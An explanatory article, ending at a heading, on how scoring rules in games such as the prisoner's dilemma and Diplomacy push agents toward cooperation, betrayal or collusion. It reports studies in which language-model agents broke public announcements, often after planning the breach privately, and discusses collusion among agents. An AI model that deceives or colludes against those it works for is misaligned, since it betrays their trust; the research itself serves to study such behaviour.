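# How scoring rules in mixed-motive games push AI agents toward deception or cooperation

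## What is a mixed-motive game, and what counts as its score?

In a mixed-motive game, the players can gain by working together and can also gain by taking advantage of one another. Game theory uses the word "game" for any situation where each party's result depends on what the others choose. Business partners, fishing fleets on a shared lake and countries negotiating over emissions all play mixed-motive games. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on groups of language models by the four elements of a game: players, the strategies open to them, payoffs and information.

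People bring their own payoffs to a game, but someone has to write a scoring rule for an AI agent. This rule turns the outcome into points or reward for each player, and the choice of rule is seldom obvious. In the board game Diplomacy, a designer can give points only for outright victory, or for survival, or for territory held at the end. An agent that keeps its promises may do well under one rule and badly under another. Researchers therefore want to know how far the scoring rule pushes agents toward honest cooperation, broken promises or collusion.

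Mixed-motive games lie between zero-sum games and pure team games. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the others' loss, so two opponents have nothing to cooperate about. In a pure team game, all the players rank the outcomes identically, so nobody has a reason to cheat. Mixed-motive games are usually general-sum, meaning that all the players can gain or lose together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive. A game with a fixed total of points can also have mixed motives if it has three or more players, because two of them can gain together at another's expense. Diplomacy has seven players, so it has mixed motives even under scoring rules that divide a fixed total.

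### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with one's accomplice, and testifying counts as defecting. With points in place of prison terms, and A's points first in each cell, a common version looks like this:

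| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates for A, meaning that it earns more whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) depends only on the order of the payoffs, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, and on each player knowing their own payoffs.

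Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing their own move alone. A player who switched to cooperation would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could rise from 3 to 5 by defecting, but it is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, a change that leaves at least one player better off and none worse off. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

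The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. It includes the two lopsided cells of the table, because nothing can raise the victim's 0 without lowering the exploiter's 5. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the frontier. This definition usefully covers an overfished lake as well as a war, but it excludes a successful swindle. The players' total does differ between the two cases, at 5 points for a swindle and 6 for mutual cooperation, but if the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 6, the totals are equal.

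The sizes of the payoffs also matter when the game is repeated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on their draft, described a strategy that can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*. Against this strategy, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*), while defecting from the start earns 5 and then 1 a round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If both players know which round is the last, they have reason to defect in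 that round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

### Three places where a score acts

A person can read the payoff table before deciding what to do. For an AI agent, the payoffs can appear in three separate places: the training reward, the objective stated in the prompt, and the metric an evaluator later uses to rank agents.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the training reward for the result, and is adjusted so that higher-reward actions become more likely. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use this method to train language models on two-player social dilemmas. They run a game many times from the same random starting conditions and compare each run's return with the average of the others, so that the remaining differences come from the agents' own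 choices. The reward can differ from the points in the payoff table. In the same games, Piche and colleagues train some agents on their own points and others on the sum of both players' points.

The opponents often come from self-play, in which an agent trains by playing copies of itself. An agent that trains only against its latest version can become strong against recent versions but weak against older ones, so Piche and colleagues store past versions and draw some opponents from them. Self-play is well justified in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Mixed-motive games give no such guarantee and can have many incompatible equilibria. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or on the right. An agent that has learned one convention from its own copies may fail with strangers who have learned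 the other.

A stated objective, such as an instruction to earn as many points as possible or to finish ahead of the opponent, acts only through the model's response to the text and leaves its parameters unchanged. A ranking metric affects agents only after play, when developers use the ranking to decide which agent to release or what to train for next.

All three differ in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a benchmark in which general-purpose chat models play Diplomacy with negotiation. The models were not fine-tuned for the game, so their training reward came from other tasks. The prompts give minimal instruction, to capture how the models behave without coaching. The ranking is based on each model's game score as France at the end of the game year 1925, over 20 matches. If one of these models lies to an ally, the lie must come from the prompt, the situation or habits the model already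 had, because it was never trained on that game score.

### Talk that binds nobody

Many of these games let the agents exchange messages before they act, and these messages are usually cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". The messages do not change the payoffs directly, but the listener's reaction to them does.

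Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether a listener should believe a message about the speaker's own plans. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message passes both tests. If player A tells player B "I will cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma, the message fails both. A wants B to cooperate whatever A intends to do, because B's cooperation raises A's payoff from 0 to 3 if A cooperates and from 1 to 5 if A defects. If B believes the promise and cooperates, A earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it.

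How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the parties' interests agree. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, describes the two extremes for one speaker and one listener. With common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as "babbling", where the messages carry no information. When interests partly agree, as in a mixed-motive game, messages can be partly informative, so the listener has some reason to pay attention even though the speaker has some reason to mislead.

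In game theory, a promise in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma should change nothing, because a rational listener would ignore it. But Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. According to Piche and colleagues, language models start out with human-like social norms from their earlier training. Such trust makes cooperation possible where the theory predicts none, but it also lets players gain by lying.

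### Telling deception from betrayal and collusion

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. On the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is saying something you believe to be false with the intention that the hearer believe it, whether or not the hearer does. Deceiving is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which can be done with a true statement. A Diplomacy player deceives without lying if she truthfully says that her fleet will stay in port and this leads her neighbour to overlook her army, as she intended. For studying scores, the definition also needs a motive, so deception here means causing another player to believe something false in order to gain by it.

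Researchers compare the messages, moves and points in a game's record, since it doesn't show beliefs or motives. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a lie whenever an agent's action differs from its public announcement. Across nine language models and six classic games, each played once, the two differed in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. The figure therefore measures how readily models break commitments they didn't choose to make, which falls short of deception.

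They then sort the mismatches by who gains and who loses, which a bare count of lies doesn't show. They compare the agent's payoff and a measure of the group's welfare with what both would have been if the agent had been honest and everyone else had kept their word. A selfish lie raises the agent's payoff and lowers the group's welfare. An altruistic lie lowers the agent's payoff and raises the group's welfare. A win-win lie raises the agent's payoff without harming the group, and the remaining cases, which help neither, count as sabotage. In the table above, with the sum of points as the group's welfare, a player who announces cooperation to a cooperator and then defects gains 2 points while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the lie is selfish. A player who announces defection to a defector and then cooperates loses 1 point while the total rises from 2 to 5, so the lie is altruistic.

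To get closer to intention, much the same team added a private stage in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, for ten rounds. The team classed a broken announcement as premeditated if the plan already contained both the false announcement and the different action, and the agent followed it through. They classed it as impulsive if the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. The share was only 4.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody suffers. The team concede that a written plan is also generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action. The plan is better evidence of the model's intent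 than the announcement alone, but it doesn't show that intent directly.

One of their results shows why the gains and losses belong in the definition. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish. Groups of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, and groups of GPT-5.2 broke theirs 96.7% of the time. But the Llama agents were announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 points each on average, close to the 3 available when everybody orders the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish and got the equilibrium payoff of 2. If we only compare messages with actions, the Llama groups look slightly more dishonest, although they gave up the selfish choice and nobody lost by it.

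Betrayal is breaking an agreement or a pattern of cooperation for gain, whether or not a lie came first. It can be identified by comparing the agent's latest move with what it had agreed to or had been doing. An agent that cooperates silently for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has betrayed its partner without saying anything false. An impulsive breach can also be a betrayal without prior deception, if the agent meant its promise when it made it. Deception can also occur without betrayal, as when a seller invents a rival offer but breaks no agreement.

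Cooperation among some agents becomes collusion when it harms others whom the designer meant to protect, as when firms keep prices high at their customers' expense. The two robbers who stay silent are cooperating according to the payoff table, but the prosecutor may see their silence as collusion. You can't detect collusion from the players' scores alone, because the payoff table may not include those it harms.

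### Where researchers run the tests

Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from five kinds of environment. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate non-binding agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In negotiation benchmarks, agents divide goods that they value differently, such as the hats, books and balls in one game that Piche and colleagues use. Social dilemma environments repeat the prisoner's dilemma or extend it to a group, such as one where agents choose how many fish to take from a lake and the stock collapses if the total catch is too large. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, some players have a secret identity and win by keeping the others from discovering it. In simulated markets, agents compete to sell goods and set their own prices, and buyers pay more if the sellers cooperate.

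## How does a change of score change the best way to play?

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and the designer changes only how each player's score is calculated from those points. The table gives player A's score for each outcome under four scoring rules. In the last rule, *w* is the weight given to B's points.

| A's score | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only A defects | Both defect |
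|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Own points minus B's | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of both players' points | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Own points plus *w* times B's | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* | 5 | 1 + *w* |

### Rescoring the prisoner's dilemma

On own points, defection dominates in a single round, but in a repeated game B's threat to defect for good after a betrayal can keep A cooperating if *d*, the chance of another round, is at least one half. In a game that never ends, *d* can instead be the discount factor, the value to A of a point in the next round relative to a point now. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment of mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). With these labels, cooperation does at least as well as defection when

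*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what A gains in the round of the betrayal, and the denominator adds what A then loses in each later round. A bigger temptation or a milder punishment therefore raises the discount factor that cooperation needs. Human players also respond to the size of the payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes an experiment in which Al Chammah and a different Rapoport, Anatol, compared seven versions of the game and found cooperation rates between 26.8% and 77.4%. The lowest rate came from payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, for which the formula requires a *d* of 0.96.

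If each player is instead scored on the difference in points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 0, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Defection still dominates, since it earns 5 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. Repetition no longer helps either, because the formula gives (5 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1, which means any discounting makes betrayal pay. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) shows more generally that scoring a symmetric two-player game on the difference always makes it zero-sum. Different games can also become identical when scored this way. If mutual cooperation paid 300 points each instead of 3, the row of differences in the table would not change, and an agent scored on differences would have no reason to care about the increase.

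A player scored on the sum of both players' points should cooperate whatever B does. The total is 6 rather than 5 if B cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if B defects. This depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff were 7, defecting on a cooperator would produce a larger total than mutual cooperation, so the player should defect if B cooperates.

Setting the weight *w* to −1 scores A on the difference in points, 0 on its own points and 1 on the sum. Against a defector, A does better by cooperating when 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, which means *w* is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, the two moves tie at *w* = 2/3, where 3 + 3*w* equals 5, and cooperating does better above that. Cooperation therefore dominates from 2/3 upward. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, so the stable outcomes of a single round have one player cooperating and the other exploiting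 it. As a designer raises *w* from 0, agents may therefore start to accept exploitation before they start to cooperate with each other.

*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), which treats a positive weight on others' payoffs as altruism and a negative one as spite, finds that more altruism raises a group's total payoff or leaves it unchanged at stable equilibria. A group of altruists can end up with a lower total than a selfish or spiteful group, but only at unstable equilibria.

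Designers can get the same effect by making agents share their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. With two players, keeping a share *s* and handing over the rest amounts to putting a weight of (1 − *s*)/*s* on the other player's reward, so a weight of 2/3 means keeping 60%. At 50%, each agent in effect receives the team's reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that agents must share almost all their rewards in some games with many players. In others, the share they must give up need not grow with the number of players if the transfers follow a suitable pattern.

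### When only the winner scores

When three or more players compete and only the winner scores, two can gain by ganging up on a third, and each may then gain by abandoning the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) describes a small game called Gifting in which both happen. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When these chips run out, whoever holds the most chips received from others gets 1 point, and tied winners share it.

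If everybody throws their chips away, all three players tie and get a third of a point each. No player can gain by giving a chip to another player instead, because that only helps a rival. But if two players swap chips, they tie for first place and get half a point each. Suppose B has given A a chip, A has promised one in return, and the players throw every other chip away. If A keeps the promise, they both get half a point, but if A throws the promised chip away, A wins alone and gets the whole point.

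Now suppose every chip held at the end is worth one point, with no prize for winning. A still has B's chip, and A's own chip is gone whether A gives it away or bins it. A gets one point either way, so keeping the promise doesn't lower A's score. In this game, the temptation to betray comes entirely from the rule that only the winner scores. Diplomacy players face a more complex version of the same choice, since the game's scoring systems differ in how much a shared result is worth.

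Such dilemmas are common in simple games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games in which each player has two moves and the payoffs always add up to 1. In 54% of them, the third player had some fixed way of playing that put the other two in a social dilemma. The sample covers only symmetric games of one simple form, so the figure is weak evidence of how often alliances pose this problem in larger games.

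### When the players know the last round

A known last round gives players a reason to defect, but how much they gain depends on the scoring rule. Two players who cooperate throughout a 200-round match get 600 points each. If one of them instead defects in the last round, it finishes with 602 points and the other with 597. The defection raises that player's own total by only a third of one per cent, but it turns a draw into a win if the evaluator counts match wins.

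An organiser can hide when a game will end or exclude agents that exploit the ending. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the political scientist Robert Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance of each move being the last in his second computer tournament. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.997, far above the 0.5 that cooperation needs. He actually drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but the programs did not know them. The organisers of a later tournament, described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, hid the number of rounds and left out any strategy that defects on the last round. Results from such tournaments are evidence about play when the end is unknown, so they should not reassure anyone about agents that know when a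 task ends.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to his first tournament. Each of the 14 entries played matches of a fixed 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and entrants were told to maximise their total points over all the matches. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move, won with an average of 504 points a match. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have given 600.

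Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent within a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so the opponent is always the first to collect 5 points from a cooperator. Tit for tat gets those 5 points back if the opponent cooperates again while it is still retaliating, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind. It won the tournament because its matches produced many points for both sides. Axelrod attributed its success partly to its being "non-envious", meaning that it did not try to outperform the opponent.

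When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the same 15 programs by matches won, tit for tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins had finished in the bottom five on points. The rankings by wins and by points were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and the same payoffs, the correlation between points and wins was −0.45, though some of those entries were colluding with one another.

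The runner-up on points, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, shows how little separates the two ways of playing. It beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, the scores that result from 198 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by two defections. The defector gets 5 and then 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as two more rounds at 3, while tit for tat ends up 5 points worse off. Defecting against tit for tat therefore gained the program no extra points. Ranked by matches won, the program came second, with 11 wins.

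This reranking changes the metric but keeps the same programs. If Axelrod had told his entrants that match wins would count, they would presumably have written different programs, and the field would have been less cooperative. But Rapoport and colleagues judge from the descriptions that most entrants had designed their programs to win individual matches despite the instructions. If so, even expert designers did not fully follow the objective they were given.

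The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final, still scoring them on points. Tit for tat won only 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. Eight programs that Axelrod called "nice", meaning roughly that they were never the first to defect, together won 99.7%. These results support cooperation under total-points scoring more strongly than they support tit for tat in particular.

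Reruns of the second tournament support the same conclusion. Knight and colleagues restored the original code of the 63 strategies and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate related strategy by Otto Borufsen came first in 31%. They conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament with 176 strategies, run 50,000 times, which tit for tat never won.

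### Spite, imitation and competitive prices

A relative score can arise even if nobody announces one. Natural selection, like any process that keeps the best performers and drops the others, favours whoever does better than the rest of the population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that such selection makes players in a finite population "spiteful", meaning that they act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. The effect is stronger in small populations.

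In a population of *N*, taking a point from one rival lowers the rivals' average by 1/(*N* − 1). A player trying to beat that average therefore puts a weight *w* of −1/(*N* − 1) on each rival's payoff. With two players, the weight is −1, as in the difference score. With 101 players, it is only −0.01, so a player has little reason to give up its own points to harm a rival.

The same reasoning applies to firms. Schaffer argued in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, one that gives up some profit can outlast its profit-maximising competitors if it harms them more than itself. Take two firms that make the same product at no cost, and let the price be 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If they collude, each makes 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 18. If each instead maximises its own profit given the other's output, both make 4 units and earn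 16. If one then raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3 and its profit drops to 15, but it now ranks ahead of its rival, whose profit drops to 12.

A rival that copies whoever earned more will now make 5 units as well. Raising output again puts a firm ahead of its rival, until each firm makes 6 units and the price falls to zero, which in this example is the cost of production. Economists call this competitive result the Walrasian outcome. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997), firms reach it by imitating their most successful competitors. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that in theory this result breaks down if the firms' costs differ even slightly. In their experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted market behavior well.

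This spite benefits buyers. Relative scoring can suppress collusion because it removes the gain from keeping prices high, just as it removes the gain from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The inventor Lundgren has proposed using it for this purpose. *Method and apparatus for preventing oligopoly collusion*, a patent text related to Lundgren's earlier application, describes paying managers according to their firm's profit relative to others in the industry. This puts the managers in a zero-sum game, where a rise in everybody's profits leaves their pay unchanged. But such pay rewards a manager for damaging a rival as well as for running the firm better, and with three or more firms, two can still gain by combining against another.

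### When honest messages are an equilibrium

The score also affects how much the players can believe each other. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something a receiver needs in order to act. In the standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses an action and wants it to equal the number. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed bias *b*. Each player loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they prefer.

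If *b* is zero, the sender can report the exact number. With any positive *b*, exact reports fail because a sender who was believed would exaggerate, but vague reports can still work. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and Wolitzky derives that each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. For *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.3. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. A sender with a lower number prefers to say "low" and one with a higher number prefers to say "high", so both messages are honest but imprecise. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries information.

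If the sender's score includes *w* times the receiver's payoff, the bias changes from *b* to *b*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1, the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the sender can credibly distinguish three intervals instead of two. With *w* = −0.6, the bias rises to 0.25 and no honest communication is possible. At *w* = −1, the sender is scored on its own payoff minus the receiver's. It then wants the highest possible action whatever the number is, so the receiver should ignore its message. In this example, moving toward relative scoring ends honest communication before the score becomes fully relative.

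A player's promise about its next move may also reveal nothing about what it will do, as Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, so a hunter who expects to be believed has reason to keep a promise to hunt stag. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, because the rabbit hunter gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner hunts stag. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The problem depends on the lone rabbit hunter getting 8. If that payoff were 6, someone planning to hunt rabbits would want the partner to know it.

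Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help in Aumann's game anyway, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message about their intended move, and then both chose. In three versions of the stag hunt, senders announced the cooperative move 95% of the time, and 94% of those who announced it then played it. Without messages, players chose that move only 29% to 40% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only 12% of those followed through. Senders mostly kept their word when the payoffs gave them a reason to.

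People depart from Aumann's prediction more in some set-ups than in others. Their behaviour came closer to the prediction when Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, let both players send messages in a similar game. According to Charness's account of an earlier version of their work, players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time and chose it 42% of the time. When they could not communicate, they chose it 19% of the time.

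### What an equilibrium leaves open

An equilibrium analysis identifies the outcomes that can persist under a scoring rule, but not which of them a learning agent will find. When the prisoner's dilemma repeats with a high enough *d*, own-points scoring supports both lasting cooperation and permanent defection. In the Gifting game, what an agent learned depended on the other players. When Hughes and colleagues trained three agents separately on their own rewards, all three learned to throw their chips away. When they kept the same scoring rule but replaced one agent with a program that returned another agent's gifts, the agent whose gifts were returned learned to give and shared first place with the program.

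## What do the different ways of scoring Diplomacy reward?

Allan Calhamer published the board game Diplomacy in 1959. Seven players each run a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. The first player to control 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Players call this a solo.

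Each game year has two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn, and a winter round in which the powers build or remove units to match their number of centres. Before each movement round, the players can talk in private. They then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. No unit can enter an occupied province without support, so a power that wants to grow usually needs a neighbour's help, but the rules do not require the neighbour to keep a promise to help.

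The surviving players can also end the game by agreeing to a draw. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, note that games between experienced players often end this way because the players work together to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. Much of the play therefore depends on how a draw is scored.

### Scoring a game that nobody wins

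Diplomacy's rulebooks never settled how to score an unfinished game. According to *To Whom Tribute is Due* (Fogel, 2020), Calhamer's first text called such a game a draw but did not explain whether a draw was a shared win. The 1961 edition made the player with the most pieces the winner when a time limit ran out. The 1971 edition let survivors "share equally in a draw" but also let them agree at a time limit that the largest power had won.

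Players have since adopted two main rules, both of which give the whole pot to a solo winner. Draw-size scoring splits the pot equally among the survivors, so each of *n* survivors gets 1/*n*. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each survivor a share in proportion to the square of their centres. A player *i* with *C<sub>i</sub>* centres gets

*C<sub>i</sub>*² / (*C*<sub>1</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *C*<sub>7</sub>²).

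Suppose France, Turkey and England survive with 15, 12 and 7 centres. The squares are 225, 144 and 49, which add up to 418, so France gets 225/418, or 0.54 of the pot. The table compares this result with others the three could reach from it. Shares are in the order France, Turkey, England.

| Change | Centres | Draw-size shares | Sum-of-squares shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 12, 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.34, 0.12 |
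| Turkey takes 3 from England | 15, 15, 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 |
| Turkey takes 3 from France | 12, 15, 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.54, 0.12 |
| France takes 2 from England | 17, 12, 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.31, 0.05 |
| France takes 2 from Turkey | 17, 10, 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.23, 0.11 |
| France and Turkey eliminate England | 17, 17, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

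Under draw-size scoring, France and Turkey both gain by eliminating England, and neither gains by taking a centre or two from the other. An alliance between them is therefore fairly safe until one of them can win. If France can take three centres from Turkey at once, it reaches the 18 needed to win, and its share of the points rises from a third to all of them.

Under sum-of-squares scoring, France's score falls if it eliminates England and ends up level with Turkey. Its score falls even when Turkey takes three of England's centres and France keeps all 15 of its own, so France has a reason to protect England. But France can now gain from betraying an ally without winning solo. If it is allied with Turkey, it scores 0.66 by taking two centres from Turkey and 0.63 by taking two from England.

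Fogel describes human play in the same terms. With draw-size scoring, players look for a good ally early and stay with them all game, while sum-of-squares scoring gives them a significant incentive to break the alliance midway and go for a large total. Fogel also calculated the average value of one more centre over every possible board without a solo. Draw-size scoring gave the strongest incentive to survive and none to take the lead. Of the four systems compared, only sum-of-squares scoring gave the leader much reason to keep growing. These averages treat every board as equally likely, although some boards are more likely than others in real games, and Fogel does not report how many alliances players kept or broke.

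Squaring the centres also leaves weak powers with almost nothing to gain. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a 2019 discussion on webDiplomacy, one player pointed out that a survivor with a single centre gets between 1/546 and 1/184 of the pot. Under draw-size scoring, the same survivor gets at least a seventh. According to Fogel, players reduced to three centres or fewer often start serving a stronger power or acting on considerations from outside the game. An AI agent in that position would also get little guidance from its score, so its behaviour would depend more on its other habits.

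Other formulas fix one problem but create another. In *Scoring systems*, the player teccles (2020) suggested scoring survivors in proportion to their centres, which would give France, Turkey and England 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. Small powers then have something to defend, and France's score no longer changes when Turkey takes centres from England. Another player replied that this removes the incentive to pull back the leader. Fogel's system, Tribute, restores that incentive by making each of the other survivors give the leader a point for every centre it holds above six. Taking a centre from the leader then earns a player 2 points out of 100, against 1 for taking it from anyone else. But the survivors also split 66 points equally, and a critic in the same discussion objected that cutting a three-way draw to two therefore earns each remaining player another 11.

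### Dividing a fixed pot

Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both divide a fixed pot, so they are zero-sum. One participant in the 2019 discussion, captainmeme, doubted that the rules were meant to work this way. captainmeme read "share equally" to mean that every survivor gets the same result however many there are, as if a solo win were worth 100 points and any draw were worth 10 to each survivor. A seven-way draw would then total 70 points and a three-way draw 30, and nobody would gain by eliminating a small power just to shrink the draw. captainmeme thought a website with long-term rankings had to use a fixed pot anyway, because otherwise people could climb the table by playing more games.

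AI researchers have often used a fixed pot too. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, an agent for the version of Diplomacy without messages. One of its neural networks estimates each power's final sum-of-squares share from the board, and SearchBot uses these estimates to compare moves, so the scoring rule affects its play as well as its ranking. In anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, the host of each game chose the rule, so SearchBot may sometimes have planned for one rule and received points under another. It averaged 26.6% of the pot, where an average player gets a seventh, or 14.3%. *DipLLM* (2025) also compares agents by their sum-of-squares shares, in games where one agent faces six copies of another.

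The game score in *Democratizing Diplomacy* adds the number of years a model survives to the number of centres it holds, plus a point for each year a win comes early. When a model captures another player's centre, it gains a point and that player loses one. But eliminating a player takes years off that player's score without adding them to anyone else's, so the players' combined score can rise or fall.

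### Paying for peace

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the game so that all seven players could gain together. Players may keep fewer units than they have centres, and every winter each player earns welfare points equal to their number of centres minus their number of units. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and no units earns five points but has no defence. Points accumulate until the game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to maximise their own total, so there is no winner.

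The team wanted a benchmark for cooperation that met three criteria. First, all the players should be able to do better by working together, and each should have a rational reason to do so. Second, skilled play should depend more on cooperation among everyone than on betrayal or on alliances against other players. Third, the game should include bargaining problems, in which players prefer different good outcomes and risk a worse one for everybody if they fail to agree. Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Its total score is fixed, so every outcome is on the Pareto frontier, and the players' combined score is the same whether or not they agree.

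Mukobi and colleagues also considered a simpler change that would stop the game after a fixed time and score each player by the square root of their centres. Under this rule, a player with five centres would gain 0.21 points from a sixth and lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so a fight with even odds of gaining or losing a centre would lower their expected score. The team expected players to occupy the neutral centres and then stop moving their units, perhaps until near the end. They rejected the rule because this kind of peace takes little skill, whereas players in Welfare Diplomacy have to agree on how to disarm without tempting anybody to attack.

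### When disarmament is an equilibrium
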